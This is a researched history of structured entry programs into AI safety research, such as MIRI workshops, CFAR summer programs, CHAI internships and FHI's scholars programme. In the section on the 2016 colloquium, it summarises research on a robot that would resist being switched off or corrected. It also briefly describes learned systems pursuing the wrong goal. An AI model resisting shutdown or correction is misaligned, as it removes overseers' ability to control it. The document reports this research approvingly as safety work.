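# History of structured entry programs into AI safety research, 2015 to 2026

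## What is an entry program into AI safety research, and why did the field need one in 2015?

AI safety is the field that aims to reduce risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Alignment research is the part of it concerned with whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) separated this problem of misalignment from strategic risks, which come from how influential actors respond to the technology. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 survey by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives an example of misalignment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. It does this by pursuing a badly chosen goal with great ability, not by misunderstanding anyone.

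Some AI safety work is not technical. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), a summary of a career review, divides the work into technical research, forecasting and strategic research, with room for economists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists and mathematicians.

An entry program is an organised activity with a start, an end and admitted participants, meant to bring people into AI safety research. Job advertisements and research forums where anyone can post do not count.

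### Five kinds of program

Since 2015, organisers have run entry programs in five main forms. The terms below for bootcamps, fellowships and residencies are as of 2026. Most come from *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), compiled for people outside the usual academic and company hiring routes.

| Kind | Length | Cost to the participant | What it teaches | What the participant leaves with |
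|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop or retreat | A weekend to about three weeks | Time off; the host often pays for travel | Open research problems, through discussion | Contacts, sometimes a joint project |
| Reading-group course | Some weeks, part-time | Usually only spare time | The main arguments and research agendas, through set readings and a facilitator | An overview of the field and a group of peers |
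| Bootcamp | Four to five weeks, full-time | Time off; the program pays for travel, lodging and meals | Technical skills, usually machine-learning engineering | Practical skill, but seldom research of one's own |
| Mentored fellowship | Ten weeks to five months | Forgone salary, less a stipend | Research, by way of a project under an experienced researcher | A paper or project, and a mentor who can vouch for it |
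| Residency | Six weeks to two years | Little or none, since the placement is paid | Little that is formal; residents bring their own expertise | A larger body of research |

The reading-group courses that appear most often in this history are run by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety and governance online. ARENA, in London, is a typical bootcamp. It asks applicants to know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. Its organisers publish the whole curriculum, so people who don't get a place can work through it at home. A fellowship can't be published in the same way, because most of what a fellow gets is a mentor's attention.

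The largest mentored fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs in Berkeley and London. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, fellows receive a trainee stipend of $5,000 a month for ten weeks, equivalent to $60,000 a year. They also receive $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. MATS also has a residency for researchers who already have a substantial body of work, and it pays them at staff level, between $155,000 and $285,000 a year by Larkin's figures. Policy research fellowships are organized much like technical ones. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a fellowship from January to April in which each fellow carries out a governance project under expert guidance.

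Program names don't reliably indicate any of this. MIRI called the participants in its three-week summer program of 2015 "fellows", although its length and content were closer to those of a workshop. The residency at the AI company Anthropic can be as short as six weeks, shorter than any of the fellowships above, but it takes established technical leaders and pays them. OpenAI (2026) called a placement of nearly five months a fellowship.

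### The field around 2015

In 2014 two institutions did almost all the work on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford University, studied threats to civilisation, including AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates MIRI's founding, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to 2000 and FHI's to 2005. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the two institutions together spent $1.75 million in 2014, and the whole field spent about $3.3 million in 2015.

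Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in 2015 and listed five small organisations. It had financial figures for only two, MIRI and FHI, at roughly $1 million a year each, because the other three were too new. It also said that very little of the attention to AI safety came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data and which was then advancing fastest.

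Estimates of the number of people are less reliable, but thirty or fewer is probably about right for 2015. The model in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 50 full-time workers for that year, but it assumes every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. It therefore counts the 30 safety researchers it assigns to Google DeepMind in 2025 from 2010 onward. A reader who was around at the time recalled at most 30 people doing what they would have counted as research on existential risk from AI, and the model's creator agreed that 50 was too high. The lower figure is one person's recollection, but the team sizes in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* are consistent with it. MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers,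 most of whom had only just arrived.

The field was so small that it had few posts to fill. MIRI's research team doubled at around this time, and MIRI then stopped actively looking for researchers for six months. But 80,000 Hours reported in December 2015 that some employers, particularly those with strong academic ties, found it harder to identify researchers they wanted to hire than to raise money. It based the report on conversations with leaders in the field, including the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies, and described the shortage as recent and possibly temporary. Employers in every field complain about applicants, so the report is not strong evidence by itself. Still, employers with few vacancies could have struggled to fill them if few people could already do the research.

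Many researchers were interested in AI safety in 2015. Early that year, the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, invited researchers to apply for grants. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI received about 300 applications requesting a total of nearly $100 million. The money no doubt attracted some applicants who had not previously been interested in the subject. Even so, at least ten times as many researchers were willing to submit a proposal as were working on the problem full-time.

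Universities did little to train people who had that interest. 80,000 Hours recommended a PhD as the natural next step for most people, and said technical work required the ability to do well in a top-20 graduate program in computer science or mathematics. In the same review, it warned that the broader academic community neither integrated nor much respected research on AI risk, which made working on it professionally risky. Students could do a doctorate in a related field, but rarely in AI safety itself. Open Philanthropy still listed as an open question whether a philanthropist could help by funding doctoral, postdoctoral or fellowship programs. As late as February 2017, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* raised the idea of creating a PhD or master's course in AI strategy and policy at an existing institution.

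That left personal contact as the way in. MIRI had no official internships or volunteer posts in 2015. Someone who wanted to work there would typically study its published problems, join or start a local discussion group, get to know the staff at a workshop in Berkeley, do some research as a contractor, and perhaps end up with a full-time job. MIRI called the discussion groups MIRIx and paid for their snacks. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a February meeting of one such group, where four people went through three papers on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, spending most of their time on one of them. The material drew on first-order logic, computability theory, information theory and semidefinite programming, a technique of mathematical optimisation. Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop in May, and by November 2017 MIRI's attendance lists gave MIRI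 as Eisenstat's employer. The route therefore worked for someone who could study such papers in a small group without a teacher.

### MIRI's workshops before 2015

The workshops central to that route were the closest thing the field had to an entry program. MIRI (2013) counted a November 2012 meeting of four people as its first workshop: Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They spent eight days on self-reference in logic.

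The problem that motivated the four participants comes from Löb's theorem. If a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a problem for an AI that acts only on what it can prove and is considering whether to build an improved version of itself. If the successor reasons in the same system, the AI cannot prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. The participants approached it through a related result, Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. They replaced true and false with probabilities and proved that a system could then describe the probabilities it assigns without running into the classical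 paradoxes. The proof showed that such an assignment exists but gave no way to compute it.

MIRI planned its second workshop, in April 2013, in two stages. Eight newcomers, most of them from Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley, would join the original four for nine days, and the four would then continue alone for thirteen more. One paper from the workshop studied the prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle in which two players each gain by betraying the other, with computer programs as the players. It showed how programs that can read each other's source code may cooperate by proving things about one another.

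MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists seven of these meetings between November 2012 and May 2014, with 4 to 13 people at each. Thirty-five people filled the 68 places, and the seventh workshop admitted only people who had attended before. Of the 34 who came from outside MIRI, six appear in later lists as MIRI staff. One of them, Nate Soares, attended in December 2013 as a Google employee and became MIRI's executive director in 2015. Six is a large number for a group of seven research fellows, but it is hard to tell how much the workshops contributed to these hires, since MIRI chose whom to invite and used the meetings to assess candidates. The workshops also included very little ordinary teaching, because everyone had to be able to work on unsolved problems in logic from the first morning.

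In 2015 MIRI widened its outreach. Between May and August it held six introductory workshops in Berkeley. Each lasted three days, covered one topic from MIRI's research agenda, and had nine to eleven participants, four of them MIRI staff. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* records $250,000 from FLI over three years for workshops and research. In July 2015 MIRI held its first summer program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making.

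### First runs, 2012 to 2026

Two more organisations come up repeatedly in the years after that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does experimental work on alignment, grew to a noticeable size in 2021.

| Date | Program |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | MIRI research workshops |
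| May 2015 | MIRI introductory workshops |
| July 2015 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program, with CFAR |
| April 2018 | AI Safety Camp |
| By July 2018 | CHAI research internships |
| 2018 | FHI Research Scholars Programme |
| 2021 | AGI Safety Fundamentals, later a BlueDot Impact course |
| Late 2021 | MATS |
| January 2022 | Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) |
| Summer 2022 | PIBBSS fellowship |
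| January 2024 | Astra Fellowship |
| March 2025 | Anthropic Fellows Program |
| September 2026 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
| Early 2027 (applications from August 2026) | MATS Residency |

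## What did MIRI and CFAR teach in their first programs?

MIRI's introductory workshops of 2015 lasted three days each, long enough for one topic. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR ran for MIRI that July, lasted three weeks and aimed to teach people how to do alignment research. According to Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR's Anna Salamon announced it on April 28, only ten weeks before it opened on July 7. Most people had already made their summer plans, and the organisers had considered waiting a year. They decided they would go ahead only if they could find at least 14 good participants, and they soon had enough.

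They also believed they could not have planned such a program a year earlier. Concern about AI had since become more respectable. Mathematicians who would once have been hard to interest were applying, and CFAR, which wanted to appeal to a wide audience, could now associate itself publicly with the subject.

The program was free to anyone invited, and people in exceptional financial need could get help with travel. It had no formal prerequisites, though the organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge. They expected some participants to be strong in mathematics but new to CFAR's material, and others the reverse. They also planned for participants to teach one another. MIRI and CFAR repeated the program every summer up to its fifth run in 2019.

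### From rationality to research in sixteen days

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* describes a 16-day program in four phases, with 14 attendees who included startup founders, undergraduates and assistant professors. CFAR opened with a four-day retreat on its own material, followed by a day of rest. MIRI then taught its research agenda for two days. For the next three days, participants and staff worked together on research topics, much as they would at a MIRI research workshop.

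Participants then had another day off. Over the last three days, they practised forecasting in the style of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies what makes some people good at predicting world events. They also met MIRI researchers one to one, planned further research, and discussed "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

Participants therefore spent more days on CFAR's material than on research, and only two days learning about the problems MIRI was trying to solve. That is very little time for an agenda that drew on logic, probability and decision theory, so the program presumably relied on people who had already read some of MIRI's papers or could learn the mathematics quickly.

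In 2018 the organisers renamed it the AI Summer Fellows Program, ran it for 18 days and planned for 20 to 24 participants. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2018) lists four skills that they meant to teach:

- CFAR's techniques, including some from its more advanced workshops.
- Careful reasoning about philosophically confusing questions, as practised in the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky.
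- Forecasting, both of AI itself and of what various interventions would achieve.
- Technical research, combined with attention to one's own habits of thought while doing it.

The research part included crash courses in decision theory (how an agent should choose), logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematics one hasn't worked out) and reflection (how a system can reason about itself, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises).

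A researcher who would otherwise have been interested in attending pointed out that the dates clashed with several large academic AI conferences. The organisers replied that they had to schedule around university calendars and their own staff, and would take the conferences into account next time. The clash suggests that people already working in machine learning were not the main audience.

The 2019 program ran from August 9 to 24 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Planning had improved, with applications closing on March 31, more than four months ahead. The program still began with rationality, then covered MIRI's view of the problem, then gave participants several days of research with staff, but its survey of the field was broader. According to CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, the organisers wanted participants to understand the main disagreements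 among leading researchers, and why a question that looks urgent under one set of assumptions looks unimportant under another. They particularly sought people interested in "embedded agency", MIRI's term for the problems of an agent that has to reason about a world that it is part of.

### Why teach rationality to researchers?

Unlike physics, alignment had no proven methods to teach in 2015. There was no smarter-than-human AI to test ideas on, and researchers did not agree on what a solution would look like. Someone could spend years on a mistaken approach without any experiment revealing the mistake. A lot therefore depended on the researcher's own judgement, which CFAR thought it could train.

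In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) applied the same reasoning to the whole field, arguing that poor collective thinking held back AI safety more than a shortage of people who endorsed it. People who adopt a conclusion without the reasoning behind it add to the number of supporters, but they can't help much with new questions. CFAR therefore decided to focus on the fairly small groups already working on such risks, and on students and machine-learning researchers who might join them.

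CFAR taught techniques such as double crux, which is for two people who disagree. Each looks for a "crux", a belief that, if it changed, would change their answer to the main question. If they find a crux they share, they can investigate it instead of arguing over the conclusion. For instance, two researchers who disagree about whether to study logic or neural networks might discover that both would switch sides if they had a different estimate of how soon advanced AI will arrive. They could then examine that estimate, even if they had no agreed method for settling the original dispute.

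Several of CFAR's supporters disliked the new focus. One worried that an organisation with AI safety as its explicit aim would pressure participants to accept that AI safety was important, instead of letting them think it through for themselves. A donor feared that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would favour methods of reasoning that led to that worry. A past workshop participant had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared, separate from MIRI.

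These objections apply more strongly to the summer program than to CFAR's general workshops, because MIRI helped teach it and hoped to hire from it. They don't show that the training failed, but nobody could show that it worked either, because the program had 14 to 24 participants a year and no comparison group.

### How likely is a digit of pi?

One topic participants studied was logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't looked up the trillionth decimal digit of pi will say the chance that it is a 7 is about one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it gives probability 1 to anything logically necessary and probability 0 to anything impossible, and every digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. The probability must therefore be 1 or 0, even for someone who doesn't know which.

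The theory describes a reasoner that has already finished every calculation. No real computer has done this, and an AI would often need to act before finishing its calculations. For example, it might have to guess what another program will do without having time to run it.

MIRI looked for rules that a reasoner with limited time could follow. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, explained two of them. Probabilities should respect the logical relationships that the reasoner knows about. Let A be the statement "this computation outputs a 3" and B the statement "this computation outputs a 7". They can't both be true, so even someone who is unable to run the computation should make sure that

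P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1.

Probabilities should also follow observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of pi should expect 8s and 3s equally often, even without a proof that the digits are evenly distributed.

A reasoner can satisfy the logical rule and still assign foolish probabilities. For example, it could put 91% on the trillionth digit of pi being a 7 and 1% on each of the other nine possibilities. These numbers add up to 1 and violate no law of logic, but they ignore everything known about the digits of pi. By early 2016 MIRI had one algorithm that handled logical relationships and another that handled patterns, but according to Bourgon, the two approaches seemed incompatible.

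Later in 2016 MIRI's researchers found a single method that did both, which they called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. The prices must prevent any program from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market kept charging 91 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the next digit is a 7. A program that kept betting against 7s would make unlimited profits, so the price has to fall towards ten cents. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it gave researchers a definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty that they could apply to other problems in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason.

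### Posts, papers and hires

Participants soon began writing about this material. On July 10, 2018, everyone at the summer program had a full day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts. Joar Skalse argued that two agents with the same source code can pursue different goals. Linda Linsefors wrote about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a person who forgets any earlier awakenings must judge how a coin landed. Another post connected logical uncertainty with the decision theory that MIRI favoured.

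The organisers repeated the exercise on August 22, 2019. Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* includes a post by John Wentworth on markets and logical induction. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) also highlights two posts by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of them on how a gradual improvement in AI could still give one group a decisive advantage. The number of posts is weak evidence of what the program taught, because a day is only enough for a first draft of an idea and staff wrote posts as well as participants. The posts do show that newcomers could present ideas to established researchers within two weeks of arriving.

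Skalse also co-wrote a much longer paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which examines when a trained system will pursue a goal of its own and whether that goal will match the one it was trained on. In the paper's example, a program learns to find its way through mazes and receives a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the program might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and the maze contains other red objects, a program that learned to seek red will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. MIRI supported the research, but the paper was about machine learning, which most of the field later moved towards.

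MIRI usually judged the summer program by the people it hired. MIRI announced in its *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) that it was hiring Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant as a result of its fundraiser and summer workshops. Bourgon attributed both job offers to the six introductory workshops and the summer program together. By MIRI's later count, the 2015 program led to one full-time and two part-time researchers. If the cohort was close to its minimum of 14, that is about one participant in five.

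The three weeks together may well have settled MIRI's decision to hire Bárász and Garrabrant, but MIRI had found both of them by other means. Bárász had been one of the four people at MIRI's first workshop in 2012, and in July 2016 had still not started the job. Garrabrant was already proposing conjectures at MIRI's first workshop of 2015, and worked for MIRI as a paid research associate before joining full-time.

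Open Philanthropy valued the program for the same reason. When it gave CFAR a grant of about $1 million in 2016, it expressed doubts about CFAR's management and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years. As Rice records, it named the 2015 summer program as a possible exception. It did not mention the program's teaching, but understood the program to have been relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI.

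### The 2016 colloquium

In 2016, MIRI and FHI tried to reach professors with their own research programs, who were unlikely to spend two weeks as trainees, through the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI. The series ran at MIRI's offices from May 27 to June 17, just before that year's summer program, and researchers could attend a single talk or stay for all three weeks. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) described the aim as starting conversations and collaborations among AI scientists who cared about safety but had different backgrounds and interests.

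The speakers included Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists a theme for each week: transparency, robustness, preference specification (how to tell a machine what people want), and the behaviour of agents among other agents. These topics were much closer to ordinary AI research than the summer program's crash courses were.

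Dylan Hadfield-Menell's talk on off-switches is typical. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell proposed a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot learns that it was probably doing something unwanted, so its own goal gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. The argument works if the human acts rationally, but if the human is even slightly irrational, a robot with no uncertainty about human preferences will either resist correction or be useless.

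More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, though only about 15 were there on an average talk or workshop day. The weekend workshop on preference specification drew the most interest. Some attendees built test environments for the OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing programs that learn by reward. One of these environments tested whether a program allows people to interrupt it.

MIRI reported new collaborations but did not name them. FHI published almost the same text, so its report does not independently confirm the collaborations. Attendees thought the event, which left Mondays and Tuesdays mostly unscheduled, needed more structure. MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused.

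### Workshops for programmers

By 2018 MIRI was looking for engineers as well as mathematicians. That February, it and CFAR began a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which MIRI's *September 2018 Newsletter* (2018) described as oriented towards engineers. They held eight workshops in 2018 and continued at about nine a year, with around 15 participants in each. This provided about 135 places a year, roughly six times as many as the summer program. The workshops ran until early 2020, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic.

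MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* workshops each lasted four days and took place at the same house in Bodega Bay. The organisers offered to pay for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. They recruited mainly from communities whose ways of thinking they thought suited the problem, such as functional programmers, who build software from mathematical functions. By then, about six years after MIRI's first workshop, newcomers no longer needed to be able to work on unsolved problems in logic. The sessions combined rationality training with forecasting, different researchers' views of where the technical problems lay, and possible research directions.

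AIRCS was both a course and a way for MIRI to find staff. Salamon said the organisers hoped participants would go into several kinds of AI safety work. A well-known functional programmer who collaborated with MIRI attended eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to explain AI safety to other programmers. But MIRI also sent job candidates there before deciding whether to hire them. MIRI has continued to combine training with recruitment. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (yams, peterbarnett et al., 2025) lists finding full-time staff as a main goal of an eight-week program.

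In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, described what this was like for a candidate. He applied in 2019 after Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, encouraged software engineers to apply. He took an online quiz and had two hour-long interviews. MIRI then invited him to AIRCS, because it wanted to meet him before making a decision, and also asked him to do a well-paid two-day programming task. He was puzzled that MIRI invited him before anyone had seen how he did on the task.

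CFAR's workshop exercises required participants to work on a real problem, and one of Arthur's biggest was that he needed a salary. The staff member helping him might also be asked for an opinion of him. The program included "circling", a group exercise in which people try to notice and describe what they are feeling, and Arthur found this extremely awkward in front of a possible employer. He also had to fill in a feedback form on the workshop before he knew whether he had the job. A few days after the workshop ended, Shlegeris told him he had not been hired.

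Arthur also had complaints about the content. Another participant asked why they were spending so much of a four-day AI workshop in circles, and Arthur left without knowing what a programmer could do about alignment. Some people there could cite research papers from memory, while others were new to the subject. When Arthur questioned whether the danger was as great as the staff believed, one of them told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks.

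Shlegeris replied in detail, and Arthur linked to the reply at the top of his post. Shlegeris agreed that the workshop had decided the matter. He had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but invited him as a gamble, and concluded that the guess was right. He thought he had warned Arthur about the awkwardness, and he rejected Arthur's description of circling. He also wrote that he wished he knew how to handle the situation better. Salamon stressed that recruitment was only part of the workshop's purpose, and said the organisers were making small changes in response to feedback.

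Arthur's account is one person's, and he wrote most of it after a rejection. A speaker corrected his summary of one talk, and he admitted that his memory of the workshop was unreliable. He was also grateful to have gone. Another commenter thought that most people at such events found it easier to ignore the link with hiring. Still, neither organiser denied the main problem, which is that rationality training depends on people admitting what confuses or worries them, and a candidate has good reasons to hide it. For example, Arthur told Shlegeris that the workshop would be easier if he already had an answer, then quickly added that he wasn't asking for one. He did want one, but thought saying so would hurt his chances.

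## How did university research centres take in newcomers before 2021?

MIRI's summer program lasted two or three weeks. A university could offer newcomers months of supervised research, publications, and an employer that people outside the field recognise, all of which academic careers depend on. CHAI at Berkeley and FHI at Oxford both did this before 2021. CHAI's interns each spent a few months on one project, usually under a doctoral student, while FHI hired people for two years and let them decide what to work on.

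### Interns at Berkeley

CHAI's first interns arrived in 2017, a year after the centre opened. CHAI had advertised the places jointly with MIRI, as a new and somewhat experimental program. Most interns would come for twelve weeks from early June, with basic living expenses covered. Applicants sent a one- or two-page proposal on a problem they could make progress on over the summer, tailored to a particular adviser's interests. The advisers offered guidance but warned that they wouldn't teach the material. They expected to take mostly doctoral students, along with a few exceptional undergraduates and master's students who had already done research.

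By November 2020, CHAI had relaxed its requirements. It asked for a background in mathematics and computer science, and treated research experience in machine learning as an advantage (CHAI, 2020). Both students and software engineers could apply. By 2023, applicants could send a cover letter instead of a proposal, because most interns had no project in mind when they started. Applicants took a programming test and then interviewed with individual mentors, who each decided whether to make an offer. Those with several offers chose among the mentors. At that time, internships lasted 12 to 16 weeks and paid $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 a month remotely.

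Projects tended to build on the mentor's own research. The doctoral student Adam Gleave and colleagues had found that programs controlling simulated bodies could seem robust in ordinary tests and still fail badly against an opponent trained to exploit them. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists Sergei Volodin, a master's student from Lausanne, as working with Gleave on defences. Stephen Casper, a Harvard undergraduate, worked with Daniel Filan on whether neural networks divide into modules, which might make them easier to interpret. The eight interns that summer included three undergraduates, a doctoral student and a mathematics graduate who had worked in finance for a few years.

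*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* is the clearest case of an internship leading to a major publication. Two early interns, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Jordan Alexander, wrote it with the doctoral student Rohin Shah and two Berkeley professors. They proposed that a robot can learn what people want without watching them act, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy room, people have probably taken care to walk around it, and the robot should too. This gives the robot a reason to be cautious about changing things, without a separate rule limiting its effect on its surroundings.

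The paper appeared in 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the most selective conferences in machine learning. As Russell (2020) explained in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, CHAI aimed most of its papers at such conferences because it wanted mainstream AI researchers to adopt its approach, instead of leaving it to a small and cloistered safety community. Conference papers also helped the interns because they counted with any admissions committee or employer in machine learning, whereas a post on the Alignment Forum impressed people who already cared about alignment. Most interns produced something smaller. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, most projects lead to a first-author paper at a workshop, a specialised meeting that is easier to get into than a conference and usually runs alongside one.

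Some interns moved quickly into research careers. CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019) reports that Beth Barnes took a position at DeepMind and Chris Cundy began a PhD at Stanford. Casper went on to a PhD at MIT, and ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell as the adviser. Hadfield-Menell had been a doctoral student at CHAI and one of the advisers in the first internship call, so Casper's path involved CHAI's network as well as its training.

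Interns who wanted a doctorate at Berkeley itself still had to apply in the usual way. CHAI's *Work With Us* tells undergraduates to apply through the university's ordinary graduate programs, and says CHAI can't review their applications or give feedback on them. A former intern would still have had a research project to show and a mentor who could write a reference. But CHAI publicised its successes, and it chose people who were already doing well at places like Harvard, so it's hard to know how many of them needed the internship.

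### Two years at Oxford

FHI's Research Scholars Programme began in October 2018, directed by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the institute, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI's job advertisements attracted great interest, but the candidates often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The institute therefore decided to train people itself.

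The program's subject was "macrostrategy", FHI's name for working out which present actions matter most for the very long-term future. AI, engineered pathogens and moral philosophy were all important parts of this, so the program was only partly a way into AI safety.

Scholars were university employees. FHI's *Senior Research Scholar* offers a 24-month contract at £32,236 to £36,609 a year. Senior scholars had a doctorate, or a master's degree and some research experience. Ordinary scholars might still be finishing a first degree. Applicants listed questions they were curious about and projects they thought valuable, then described two of the projects, preferably rather different ones, with no obligation to work on either. Those who passed the first round did a trial task and then an interview.

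FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* describes a structure that was largely optional for scholars. Four times a year they could spend six weeks on a small project under a supervisor. In the second year they took on a larger one for three to six months. A personal adviser met each scholar every fortnight, and a board the scholar had picked reviewed progress every quarter. If people already knew what they wanted to work on, FHI advised them to consider a PhD instead.

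Scholars used the freedom in different ways. Chris van Merwijk co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper on learned goals that MIRI also supported. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how well future versions of OpenAI's GPT language models would perform. Carina Prunkl helped write a guide to the social impact statements that a leading AI conference had begun to require. When COVID-19 arrived, several scholars turned to epidemic forecasting, and some advised the Czech and British governments.

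The program's project manager collected comments from about 11 of the first 19 scholars and published them in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020). Asked what they liked most, one answered "Definitely the near-total freedom." Another called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time. But several had struggled with the same freedom. One had expected to cope because they had written a master's thesis in mathematics with little supervision. For the thesis, however, their supervisor had supplied the theorem, and a proof is either valid or it isn't. At FHI they could use any method from any discipline, and had little way of telling whether a paper was good or whether their progress was too slow.

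Others missed working in a team, or wanted senior people who knew their subject. The amount of criticism is notable because the project manager selected and lightly edited the comments to help people decide whether to apply. It also suggests that newcomers given two years and a salary still had no reliable way to tell good research in this area from bad, a problem CFAR had tried to address with rationality training.

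FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the ten people who left in autumn 2020. Van Merwijk joined FHI's AI safety team, and Max Daniel became project manager of the program. Prunkl moved to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, and Ondrej Bajgar had an offer of a doctorate in autonomous intelligent machines, also at Oxford. Cassidy Nelson continued in biosecurity at FHI, and Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run a new institute on forecasting and uncertainty. Of the other two, one went to a technology policy centre and the other to a master's degree in economics. About half of the eight went into work clearly concerned with AI. That is a reasonable result for a program with such broad aims, but the size of FHI's cohorts therefore overstates how many people it brought into AI safety.

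### FHI's summer fellows and doctoral students

FHI also took people for shorter periods. One of its interns, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked with the economist Philip Trammell on how economic growth affects the risk of human extinction. Some research scholars had helped run summer fellowships for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared FHI's offices and promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 2020 FHI started its own summer fellowship. According to Live Forever Club's *Future of Humanity Institute launch its 2020 Summer Research Fellowship* (2020), the call was for six to twelve fellows in Oxford from mid-July to late August, who would receive a stipend and be expected to produce a research article or something similar.

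FHI took 27 fellows, more than twice the advertised maximum, from about 300 applicants. By then the pandemic had closed the office, so desk space no longer limited how many it could take. Research scholars could mentor the fellows, which gave the scholars practice in supervision and left senior staff with less mentoring to do.

FHI offered doctoral scholarships from the 2019–20 academic year. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight students full funding, office space and the chance to join the Research Scholars Programme. Applicants first had to win a place on an Oxford doctoral program in the usual way.

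### A retreat, an internship and a salaried post

The table compares the two university routes with MIRI's summer program.

| | MIRI summer program | CHAI internship | FHI Research Scholars Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 days to three weeks | 12 to 16 weeks | Two years |
| Places | 14 to 24 a year | At least 9 over 2017 and 2018; 8 in 2020 | 9 in the first round, 10 in the second |
| Support | Free food and lodging | Living expenses, later a monthly stipend | A university salary |
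| Selection | Invitation, with no formal prerequisites | Academic background, later also a programming test and a mentor's choice | Research ideas, a trial task and an interview |
| Choice of question | Mostly topics near MIRI's agenda | A project that suits a mentor | Almost anything relevant to the long-term future |
| Credential | None, though some participants got jobs at MIRI | Often a paper, and a reference from an academic mentor | Two years' employment at Oxford |

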